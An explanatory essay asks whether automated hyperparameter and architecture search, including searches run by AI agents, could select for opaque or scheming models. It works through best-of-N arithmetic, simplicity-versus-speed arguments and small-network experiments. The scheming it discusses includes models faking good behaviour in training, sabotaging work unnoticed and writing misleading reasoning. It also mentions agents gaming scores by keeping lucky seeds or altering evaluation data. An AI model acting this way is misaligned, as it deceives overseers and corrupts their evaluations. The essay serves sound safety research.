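# Whether automated hyperparameter and architecture search can select for opaque or deceptive AI models

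## How a search over training settings chooses between models

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Before training, someone has to choose settings such as the number of layers, how far each adjustment moves the weights, and when training stops. Researchers long chose these by habit and by trial and error, but software now does much of this work. A program tries one combination of settings after another, trains a model with each, and keeps whichever model scores best. Increasingly, that program is an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code on its own.

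The settings also influence which of several equally good solutions a network learns. A search that ranks models only by score may therefore select for traits that nobody measured, possibly including opacity or deception. No one has yet shown an automated search producing a scheming model, meaning one that behaves well in training in order to gain power or pursue other aims later. However, the mechanism that might produce one is made up of ordinary parts, each of which can be studied.

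### Settings and inductive bias

A *configuration* is the full set of choices behind a training run: architecture, hyperparameters, optimizer, objective and budget. The architecture is the kinds of layers a network has, how many there are, and how they connect. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone chooses, rather than one learned in training. Examples are the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and the number of layers, which is also part of the architecture. The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into adjustments. The objective is the quantity that training reduces, usually a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are.

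*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether a review is positive or negative by adding up a weight for each word or phrase in it. One hyperparameter sets how long the phrases may be. If the classifier counts only single words, it cannot distinguish a review describing a restaurant as "not busy" and its food as "tasty" from one describing the restaurant as "busy" and its food as "not tasty", because the two reviews can contain exactly the same words.

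Other hyperparameters in the example control *regularization*, which is any pressure in training against complex or drifting solutions. Training minimizes the loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and a coefficient sets how much the penalty counts. An L1 penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so the model relies on a few phrases. An L2 penalty mainly shrinks the largest weights and tends to spread the evidence over many phrases. The two models can classify reviews about equally well while relying on different evidence.

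That difference is one of *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training setup to find some solutions and not others that fit the data equally well. A person can work out the bias of a word-counting classifier from its settings, but this is much harder for a deep network. That also makes it harder to check arguments that depth or regularization favours scheming by affecting the speed or simplicity of the solutions that training finds.

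### A loop around training

Write c for a configuration and w(c) for the weights that training produces under it. The search then compares configurations by a score V, such as accuracy on examples held back from training, speed, or loss with its sign flipped so that higher is better:

w(c) = the weights that training finds under configuration c

c* = the configuration c with the best V(w(c))

*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and De Sa, 2021) describes hyperparameter search as a double loop, with training as the inner loop and the search as the outer loop. In its simplest form, the search receives one number per trial and chooses between models by that number alone, regardless of how the weights produce it.

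The two levels cannot be merged. Franceschi and colleagues point out that a program minimizing the training loss over weights and regularization settings together would always choose the weakest regularization available, whatever the data. The outer loop therefore needs a separate test, and each result from that test requires a training run, which may take hours or days. Most practical searches save time by training candidates briefly or by stopping the poor ones early.

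Search methods differ in how they pick the next candidate. Random search draws settings at random from fixed ranges. Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial, balancing settings that are likely to score well against settings whose scores are uncertain. Neural architecture search applies the same loop of proposing and scoring candidates to the network's layout. An AI agent reads the record of earlier trials, uses its knowledge of machine learning to propose a change, and in some systems rewrites the training code itself.

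Automated search over training settings has its roots in the statistics of experimental design in the 1950s. Franceschi and colleagues date the modern field from 2012, when one paper established random search as a sensible baseline and another used Bayesian search to beat a human expert's settings on an image task. Bayesian search later raised the win rate of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, from 50% to 66.5% in games against itself. Architecture search became popular in 2017, when Zoph and Le trained one network to propose the layouts of others. Later methods needed less computation, but nearly all of them still searched a space that people had designed by hand, according to *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026). Searches that use language models are less restricted because the models can write the architecture as code. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an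 agent edits the training script of a small language model, became a common testbed.

### Equal scores, different models

Many sets of weights can share the same V. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a spread of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged about 20%, with a spread of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Someone choosing among the 50 by ordinary test accuracy would have had almost no basis for the choice, yet it would have determined how well their model handled pixelated images.

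Language models show the same pattern. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same architecture and pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks, and attributes the difference to a bias in the training algorithm. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of smaller models trained from different seeds diverge and never fully converge again. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that which prompts defeat a model's safety training depends far more on the individual pretraining run than on the data.

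### Three routes to an unmeasured trait

The winning model can differ from the other candidates in a trait the score doesn't measure. This can happen because the trait correlates with the score, because it varies by chance regardless of the score, or because the search exploits flaws in the score.

*Correlated selection* is a change in T that occurs because T is correlated with V. The best-measured case is in security, where *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared architectures from ten search methods with seven designed by people. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, both groups classified about 97% of images correctly, apart from one older human design at 95%. The searched architectures were more vulnerable to most of the attacks tested, including tiny changes to an image that make the model misclassify it and hidden triggers planted in the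 model.

The proposed explanation is that popular search methods save compute by judging a candidate long before it has finished training, so they favour architectures that learn fast early on. Such architectures have a smooth loss surface and gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights) that vary little from example to example. Attackers also follow gradients, so these properties make attacks easier. Architectures drawn at random from the same search space were less vulnerable to some attacks, which suggests that the weakness comes from the selection rather than the space. Still, the comparison is observational, and the size of the effect depends on the test. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that searched architectures held up well against simple attacks but were less robust than hand-designed ones against strong attacks.

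If V carries no information about T, the selected model's value of T is a matter of chance. Over many searches, selection doesn't change the average T. But each search produces a single model, and if a company deploys it to millions of people, they all get the same value of T. The 50 image classifiers are roughly an example of this case.

A search can also game its score by finding configurations that raise V without improving the quality V is meant to measure. The collapse to minimal regularization is a harmless mechanical example. In a subtler one, Cooper and colleagues compared two optimizers on handwritten digits. One won when they spaced the learning rates by factors of two, and the other won when they spaced them by factors of ten. They then reversed a conclusion in a well-known published comparison by changing which learning rates the search could try. People chose those ranges, mostly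 in good faith. An agent with write access to the training script has more options, such as keeping a lucky seed or altering the data used to compute the score, and it can stumble on them without intending to cheat. Gaming is the hardest of these routes to estimate in advance, because it breaks whatever relation between V and quality held before the search began.

### How far the best of N trials moves a trait

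Correlated selection does allow an estimate. Suppose a search runs N independent trials. Express V and T in standard deviations from their averages across trials, assume that the two are jointly normal (bell-shaped), and let r be the correlation between them. Then

T = r·V + √(1 − r²)·E,

where E is everything about T that has nothing to do with the score. The search keeps the trial with the highest V. It never looks at E, so E still averages zero for the winner. What remains is r times the winner's score, and on average

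shift in T = r × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a handy formula for it: m(N) ≈ (0.2069 · ln ln N + 0.942)⁴. That comes to 2.50 for 100 trials and 3.14 for 700.

When the correlation r is 0.2, the score accounts for only 4% of the variation in T. The last column gives the chance that the model the search picks is among the 5% with the most of the trait.

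| Trials N | Expected best score m(N) | Shift in T if r = 0 | Shift in T if r = 0.2 | Winner in top 5% on T, if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 700 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 19% |

A shift of half a standard deviation is modest. The winner of a single search is still almost as unpredictable on T as a model picked at random, so looking at one winner would not reveal the shift. Extreme values are affected more, and after 100 trials the winner is more than twice as likely as a randomly picked model to be in the top 5% on T. Increasing the number of trials from 100 to 10,000 adds less than 0.3 standard deviations to the expected shift. If r = 0, the expected shift is zero however long the search runs, and the winner lands in the top 5% exactly 5% of the time. If r = −0.2, the expected shift is the same size in the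 opposite direction.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on r, which is hard to estimate when it is small. D'Amour and colleagues could not distinguish the correlations between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images from zero, but with 50 models they would usually have missed a true correlation of 0.2. On another test, which used photographs of objects in unusual settings, they measured a correlation of 0.22 for the same classifiers, with an interval that just includes zero, and 0.47 for a larger model, with an interval that excludes zero. Correlations of this size between a score and an untested trait are evidently not unusual, though the trait in this case was desirable.

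The independence assumption also matters, because many agents search by changing something in the current best configuration. If the trait carries over from one winner to the next and each round of edits produces fresh variation, small shifts can add up, and seven rounds of 100 trials may move T further than one round of 700. Noise reduces the shift, because the correlation between T and the measured score shrinks when most of the differences in V are due to chance.

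### Opacity and scheming are separate traits

T could stand for either an opaque solution or scheming, and the two need separate values of r. An *opaque solution* is a learned computation whose reasoning people or monitoring tools cannot readily follow. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) defines the opposite property, legibility, in similar terms: a component of a model is legible if one can state what drives it and what it produces, and a whole model is legible if one can trace why it produced one token (a word or piece of a word) and not another. Scheming, unlike opacity, concerns a model's aims and conduct that changes with circumstances.

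Opacity and scheming can occur separately. An image classifier may be thoroughly opaque and have no aims, and a scheming model might write out its plan in plain English. Opacity would make scheming harder to detect, so a clean inspection of an opaque model is weak reassurance. This does not imply that an opaque model is more likely to scheme.

Even if the score correlates with opacity and opacity correlates with scheming, the score may not correlate with scheming. If both correlations are 0.2, the correlation between the score and scheming can be anywhere from −0.92 to 1. Two equal correlations would each have to exceed about 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation between the score and scheming. An experiment in which lower loss goes with less readable computation is therefore evidence about opacity, and a claim about scheming needs separate evidence.

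Even for opacity alone, the correlation r depends on which models one counts. Oskin trained eight language models that differed only in initial weights and data order, and three failed to train properly. On one measure of legibility, how well a unit's own weights identify the inputs that drive it, those three scored 41 to 49, while the five that trained well scored 34 to 38. A search on loss would therefore have discarded the three models that scored as most legible. Oskin interprets this to mean that broken models can be deceptively legible, because they have lost much of the variety in their internal representations. The differences among the five good models are small, and five models are too few to estimate a correlation.

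### What changes when an agent runs the search

As of early 2026, skill at optimization was not the main difference between classical search methods and language models. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task, giving each method 24 hours, with five minutes per trial. The best classical method reached an average loss of 0.9768 bits per byte of text, and Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code freely, reached 0.9770. Both completed about 300 trials. Only a hybrid, in which a classical optimizer shared its internal state with the language model, did clearly better, at 0.9739.

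An agent can set up, repair and restart trials without a person, so the number of trials rises. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes two agents that spent 27 days looking for a model to recognize collisions in dashcam video. Together with an automatic sweep, they generated 42,042 candidate configurations, of which 10,469 ran to completion. By the best-of-N arithmetic, such large numbers matter less than they seem to.

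The kind of space matters more. The shift in T is measured in standard deviations of the trait across candidates, so a space with more varied candidates allows a larger absolute change for the same r. The classical methods in the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues could adjust 14 settings within fixed ranges. These included depth and weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks the weights, so even a closed space contains settings that figure in the arguments about scheming, though it excludes mechanisms that nobody listed. Once a language model writes the code, the set of reachable architectures is "essentially unbounded", as Jeong and colleagues put it, and an agent may introduce, for example, looped layers, which a network applies several times with the same weights. Agents do use this freedom. Li found that after the last bug fix in the dashcam project, the choice of architecture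 accounted for 94% of the variation in score and the finer settings for 6%.

In that project, a run finished about every four minutes, day and night, for almost a month, so no one could have read each configuration as it came in. When runs crashed, the system used a language model to diagnose the error and patch the code. Of its 64 attempts, 52 worked the first time. Li could fully parse the configuration records of only 1,337 completed runs, because the rest date from earlier versions of the record format. For most of the search, anyone tracing a trait back to a setting would first have to reconstruct the setting.

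## The argument that depth, size and regularization affect scheming

Whether an automated search could make scheming more common depends on how scheming correlates with the search's score, which nobody has measured. There is only a theoretical argument about which training setups would favour a schemer. Hubinger (2022) gave a well-known version in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and guessed that training produces schemers by default. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, made a similar argument with rough numbers and was less worried, but still put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals, understands its own situation and has had standard training on long, varied tasks.

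### Several kinds of model with the same score

Hubinger illustrates inductive bias with a toy classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped in testing, it always sorts by colour, though sorting by shape would fit the training data equally well.

Suppose that training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins during each episode (one round of the task). One model might want gold coins in that episode. Another might want the reward itself. A third, the schemer, might want something unrelated over the long run, such as paperclips, and collect coins because it expects training to alter any model that performs badly. All three collect the same coins in training.

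They may still differ in simplicity and speed. *Simplicity* depends on how much a network must store in its weights to implement an algorithm, and *speed* depends on how many computational steps the algorithm takes on each input.

Comparing models by simplicity and speed makes most sense if training reliably ends at the solution its biases favour, however the individual run goes. Hubinger calls this low path dependence and leaned slightly towards it in 2022. One piece of evidence for it was grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. But copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized in completely different ways. The differences that Chang and colleagues found between pretraining runs also count against a strong version of the assumption. If the course of a run matters that much,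 simplicity and speed are only two of many influences on which model training produces.

### What a schemer saves and what it spends

Hubinger divides a model into a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. Every candidate needs much the same world model and procedure to perform well, so only the goals differ in length. A model whose goal exactly matches its developers' has to store a description of that goal, which could be long. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including the shortest one. As developers train for more complicated objectives, the other candidates' goals get longer while the schemer's stays short, so he expects simplicity to favour the schemer eventually.

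Carlsmith thinks scheming would save a model very few parameters (individual weights). Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Leaving out honesty would then save at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. This overestimates the saving, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty in order to fake it. It can save only on the link that turns the concept into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, roughly a quadrillion, a 50-bit label can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

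On the other hand, a schemer has to do more reasoning. It has to work out from its long-term goal that it should do well in training, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to stop cooperating. If it also sabotages work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed for only the first of these tasks. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 serial steps (operations that must happen one after another). If the reasoning takes ten steps, and useful work on the task starts only afterwards, the schemer loses about 0.1% of its computation. It would have a net advantage only if saving 0.0001% of the parameters were worth more than this lost computation, and he sees no reason to expect this.

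These numbers are uncertain, as he acknowledges. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or remember its conclusion instead of deriving it again for every input. The reasoning might also need its own weights. A single neuron in a trillion-parameter model typically has thousands of weights, so adding one would cancel a saving of 50 parameters. Hubinger thinks a schemer needs no extra weights, because it reuses the general reasoning that any capable model has and works out what its trainers want each time, in temporary activations rather than stored weights.

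### What the argument predicts for each setting

One can turn Carlsmith's comparison into a break-even ratio. Let N be the number of parameters and S the number of serial steps. Let n be the parameters a schemer saves and s the extra steps it spends. Then

B = (s / S) ÷ (n / N)

is how many times more valuable a given share of the parameters must be than the same share of the steps before the schemer performs better. A higher B is worse for the schemer. Carlsmith's figures give B = 1,000, or 20 million with the 50-parameter saving. Nobody knows the real exchange rate between parameters and steps, but the formula does give directions. Adding ordinary layers raises N and S together, so B stays the same while both effects shrink. Widening the layers adds parameters without adding serial steps, so B rises.

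These directions assume that simplicity and speed matter only because spare parameters and steps improve performance, which is the reading Carlsmith finds most convincing. Training might also favour simple solutions even when they perform no better. In that case, Hubinger reasons, the size of a network mainly limits how much computation an algorithm can use. A larger network allows slower algorithms, and training selects the simplest of them, so by this reasoning a larger network favours scheming.

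Some work supports the idea that larger networks are biased towards simplicity. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. However, being computable by a narrow network is not the same as having a goal that is short to describe.

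The table shows what each reading implies when a search changes one setting and leaves the rest alone. All the entries are deduced from the argument, and no experiment has tested them.

| Change | If simplicity and speed matter only through performance | If training favours simplicity for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, same width | Balance unchanged, both effects smaller | More scheming |
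| More parameters through wider layers | Less scheming | More scheming |
| Stronger weight decay | More scheming | More scheming |
| Shared weights, same number of steps | More scheming | Unclear |
| Same layers, run more times | More scheming | More scheming |
| Latency penalty that cuts serial steps | Less scheming | Less scheming |

The two readings differ on the effect of size, which is the setting developers change most. The last column lists the effect of sharing weights as unclear because sharing leaves the computation unchanged but removes spare parameters, and the bias towards simple functions may depend on those parameters.

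The effect of weight decay is less clear than its row in the table suggests. Penalizing weights should favour simpler goals, but the penalty depends on the size of the weights rather than their number, and it would also apply to any circuitry used for scheming. Weight decay may also remove a reason to scheme. In the usual account, a model schemes to stop training from changing its goal. Hubinger points out that once a model does this successfully, its goal no longer affects its score, so only regularization still acts on the goal. Carlsmith adds that if a model knows training will keep simplifying its goal anyway, it can't protect the goal by scheming and may have no incentive to start.

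A latency penalty selects against scheming only if the search reduces latency by cutting serial steps. Faster code also reduces latency, without changing the model.

### Looped layers

Looped layers favour the schemer in two ways. A looped network has fewer parameters than an ordinary network of the same depth, which increases the advantage of a short goal. It also has more serial steps than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, which makes extra reasoning easier to fit in. With ordinary layers, parameters and steps grow together, so B stays the same. Looping adds steps without adding parameters, so if nearly all the parameters are in the layers and each layer runs R times, B falls from 1,000 to 1,000/R.

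For example, suppose a search replaces the 1,000 layers in Carlsmith's example with 250 layers that each run eight times. The number of parameters falls to a quarter, the number of steps doubles, and B drops to 125. Changing the number of ordinary layers could not lower B that far, but the schemer is still at a large disadvantage. Even if we generously assume that it saves a million parameters, each layer would have to run 1,000 times for the two sides to balance.

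Carlsmith says it isn't clear how his calculation applies to networks with more recurrent processing. A small set of shared weights also has less room for any circuitry that scheming needs, which would make scheming less likely. Looping also allows longer hidden computations, but this makes a model more opaque whatever its aims.

### Favouring speed on purpose

If extra reasoning puts schemers at a disadvantage, developers could try to increase that disadvantage. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their compute, making them plan in text that people can read, and setting better traps, so that a schemer has to think harder about whether an opportunity is real. If schemers' disadvantage in speed is much larger than their advantage in simplicity, speed only has to matter somewhat for this to work. However, such measures can make models worse at their jobs, and some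 come close to using less capable models.

Hubinger thinks a bias towards speed, meaning towards models that use the least computation, is uncompetitive. His main evidence is double descent, in which test error rises as models approach the size at which they can just fit their training data, then falls again as they grow further. Among the translation models he shows, the smallest one that fits the data has the worst test loss. He infers that selecting for the least computation gives poor generalization, and he predicts that developers will move away from it as they look for models that generalize better.

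If he is right, an automated search on held-out loss would discard the small, fast configurations because they score badly, without anyone deciding to give up a safeguard. A search on latency would tend to keep them. But the evidence may not carry over to large language models. Carlsmith reports an objection from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that current models don't fit their training data, so they aren't at the point on the curve where the problem appears. The evidence also uses the number of parameters as a stand-in for computation, which doesn't work for looped layers.

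A gentler option is to penalize computation on each input separately, so that a model thinks briefly whenever it can. Hubinger expects this to discourage scheming on easy inputs, where it would waste computation, but not on inputs that need long reasoning anyway. He thinks written reasoning may create some pressure of this kind, but he doesn't rely on it to show what the model is actually thinking, because a schemer can write whatever looks good.

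Nobody knows how much pressure would be enough. Hubinger measures the gap in bits, where each bit is a factor of two in probability. He thinks a ten-bit gap might be easy to close, while a 10,000-bit gap might require fundamentally changing how training works. Picking one model out of 10,000 supplies at most about 13 bits. A search could therefore close a small gap, but only if its score distinguished schemers from other models, which a score based on good behaviour in training can't do.

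### The dispute over counting

Behind the simplicity argument is a cruder one, which Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument. A great many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, and only a few goals would lead it to score well without scheming, so most high-scoring models are schemers. Carlsmith doubts this inference because training doesn't pick models at random. If schemers' goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to one, and each training step can rule out half of the remaining candidates, then 100 extra steps make up the difference, and a very large training run may have more than a million. He finds a "hazy" version more convincing, on which there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out.

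Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions, mainly with a parody that applies counting to generalization. Networks usually generalize to new data, and wider ones usually do it better. Counting would instead predict that networks nearly always fail on new data, because far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit it and generalize. It would also predict that wider networks do worse, because they can represent more bad functions.

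Training evidently avoids solutions that generalize badly, even though they are within reach. Belrose and Pope cite researchers who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly while scoring below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. These networks are often close in parameter space to the ordinary network, which scores 98.5%. Belrose and Pope estimate the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's conditional estimate of 25%.

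A common reply is that the parody relies on counting the wrong things. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that one should count the programs that implement a rule. A simple rule leaves many bits free to take any value, so many programs implement it. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalize, and the counting argument becomes the same as the simplicity argument. He grants that the extra computation deception needs is evidence against scheming, though possibly very weak evidence.

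*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. Similarly, the share of dangerous models depends on what one counts. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space one could choose.

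The essay's author answered with an analogy from biology. Hardly any of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet a selection process that produces legs is not hard to create. The author accepts that such counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

A counting argument alone is little help with a search over settings, because it gives no reason to expect deep networks to differ from shallow ones. Depth or weight decay can matter only by changing which functions training tends to produce. Belrose and Pope describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. They also hold that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically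 in response to a subtle cue. If deep networks work like shallow ones, the number of layers overstates the serial steps available, and the ten steps in Carlsmith's example take up more than 0.1% of them.

### Whether such biases reach as far as scheming

Inductive bias often means something modest, such as a preference for smooth functions, and one may doubt that it affects a trait as abstract as scheming. "Simple" also has several meanings. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that would reproduce the network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses for it, and a setting could affect the two differently. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a paper on an idealized method of prediction, argues more generally that any predictor has some simplicity bias, so identifying a particular one in neural networks only begins to explain how they generalize.

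The argument needs less from inductive bias than it may seem to. It assumes a model that can already plan and understand its situation, so inductive bias only has to decide between goals that produce the same behaviour. Recent work still starts from the fact that different goals can do this. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, note that several rival accounts of what AIs will want share the justification that each motivation would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It also notes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's aims might change when it reflects on them.

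Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies both criteria, simplicity and speed, to a model that seeks reward instead of scheming. Such a model is plausible because its goal is simple and it needs no unnecessary reasoning to get from that goal to good performance. It would do better than a schemer on speed and might be nearly as simple. Hubinger had doubted that wanting reward is a simple goal, because a model may find it hard to specify the reward signal in terms of the world it knows.

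None of this establishes how much changing weight decay would affect which goal a model learns. Experiments on small networks can show that a single setting determines which of two solutions a network learns, but those solutions are not goals.

Another objection is that data matters far more than architecture. Belrose and Pope expect a model's goals to reflect the behaviour in its training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) also treats data as central, but warns that bias can still produce a misaligned model. Human values involve many rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions, and training may settle on a simpler alternative even when perfectly aligned behaviour would fit the data best. Data may well explain most of the difference between companies' models, but it can't alone explain differences between candidates in a search that holds the data fixed and varies only the settings.

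Carlsmith himself questions whether the effects are large enough to matter. Differences of 0.1% or 0.0001% matter only if training is sensitive to differences that small. He thinks the effects of other choices, such as how early training stops or how much scratch space a model gets for its reasoning, could easily outweigh them. An automated search may vary such choices hundreds of times for reasons unrelated to scheming.

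## Small networks in which one setting decides what is learned

The argument about scheming assumes that changing a training setting can change which solution a network learns without changing its score. Researchers can test this on small networks by working out what a network computes or by giving it new inputs for which the solutions would give different outputs. None of these networks has goals or deceives anyone, so the results can be evidence about opacity but not about scheming.

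### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59, just as hours wrap around at 12, where 10 + 3 = 1. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has attention layers that move information between parts of the input and ordinary layers that process each part separately. The researchers trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums, tested on the rest, and kept the runs that got every test sum right, as most did.

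Many of the networks arranged the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and then used one of two algorithms. One of them, the Clock algorithm, adds the numbers' angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is 300° clockwise from the top and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible.

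The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point midway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and uses its direction from the centre.

| Sum on a 12-hour face | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 0° and 30° | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 330° and 60° | 30° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
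| 9 + 4 = 1 | 270° and 120° | 30° | 195° | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 300° and 120° | 60° | none | 0 |

The midpoints for all sums that equal 1 lie on one line through the centre, which points to 15° in one direction and 195° in the other. Doubling either angle gives the direction of 1. Each of the other answers has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. The network can do the doubling without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ordinary layers compute absolute values easily.

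The last row of the table shows the algorithm's weakness, which is that pairs with different sums can have the same midpoint. 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, as is the midpoint of 11 and 5. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The networks avoid these errors by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and all of them right with six.

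If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance in the last column of the table, so a Pizza network's confidence in the right answer, unlike a Clock network's, depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to classify networks automatically. They scored networks from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning that confidence depends more on the distance. Their example Pizza network scored 0.17 and their example Clock network scored 0.85.

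Two settings largely determined which algorithm a network learned. The first, the attention rate, sets the blend between normal attention (a rate of 1) and fixed attention that treats both inputs alike (a rate of 0). Networks learned Clock at high rates and Pizza at low rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The second was the network's width, which ranged from 32 to 512. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn Clock, so widening a network could switch it to Pizza with nothing else changed. There were exceptions to this pattern, as normal attention also produced a Pizza network after several tries at a width of 1,024.

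A search on accuracy could not distinguish the two algorithms, since all these networks score 100%. If the search also rewarded speed, it could favor fixed attention, because the network then doesn't have to compute where to attend, and it would select Pizza as a side effect. A search on loss might distinguish them, because two networks can give the same answers with different confidence. Zhong and colleagues selected runs by accuracy and did not compare their losses.

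Their results on depth are more relevant to opacity. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles. The share was 10% with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. The rest used lines, more complicated curves or other arrangements, which the researchers left for later study. Deeper networks were therefore less likely to use a method that anyone had explained, though the unexplained methods might still turn out to be easy to follow.

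### Whether the two algorithms really differ

Later researchers dispute how different Clock and Pizza are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) consider both to be versions of one method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 has remainder 1 when divided by 3, it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also has remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 7. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer down to an approximate group, and the circles together single it out. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, but they allowed that Clock and Pizza could be very different ways of carrying out the method.

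Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that even the circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a computation) are equivalent. They grouped neurons that respond to the same circle and studied the shape of each group's activity, rather than studying neurons one at a time. They trained hundreds of networks and downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. Both downloaded networks showed the flat disc produced by adding points on a circle, which is characteristic of Pizza. They concluded that a true Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

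If they are right, changing the attention rate has much less effect than the original paper reported. However, changing how the inputs are combined still made a clear difference. When a simpler network receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together, its first layer forms a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc. Zhong and colleagues had also found radically different results from this change. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the two shapes as related, because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. An agent that edits the training code could switch between the two methods by changing one line.

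Researchers can disagree about this partly because a network that gets all 3,481 sums right gives the same answers whichever algorithm it uses. The experiments can show that a setting affects the internal computation, but not that it affects behaviour. Showing an effect on behaviour would require inputs on which the two algorithms give different answers.

### Depth and the rules of grammar

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fit two different rules. One rule depends only on word order and moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The other depends on the structure of the sentence and moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules move "has" in "The dog has eaten the fish that can swim". In "The dog that can swim has eaten", the first rule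 wrongly moves "can", while the second still moves "has".

The researchers trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten random seeds for each depth, and counted how many runs eventually got more than 80% of the structurally new sentences right. Most runs at middle depths succeeded, while the shallowest and deepest models succeeded rarely or not at all. A second task, on verb forms, showed the same pattern. Depth therefore affected which rule a model learned, but not in a consistent direction, so the effect of adding layers to a small model may not continue in a large one. Each extra layer also added parameters, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

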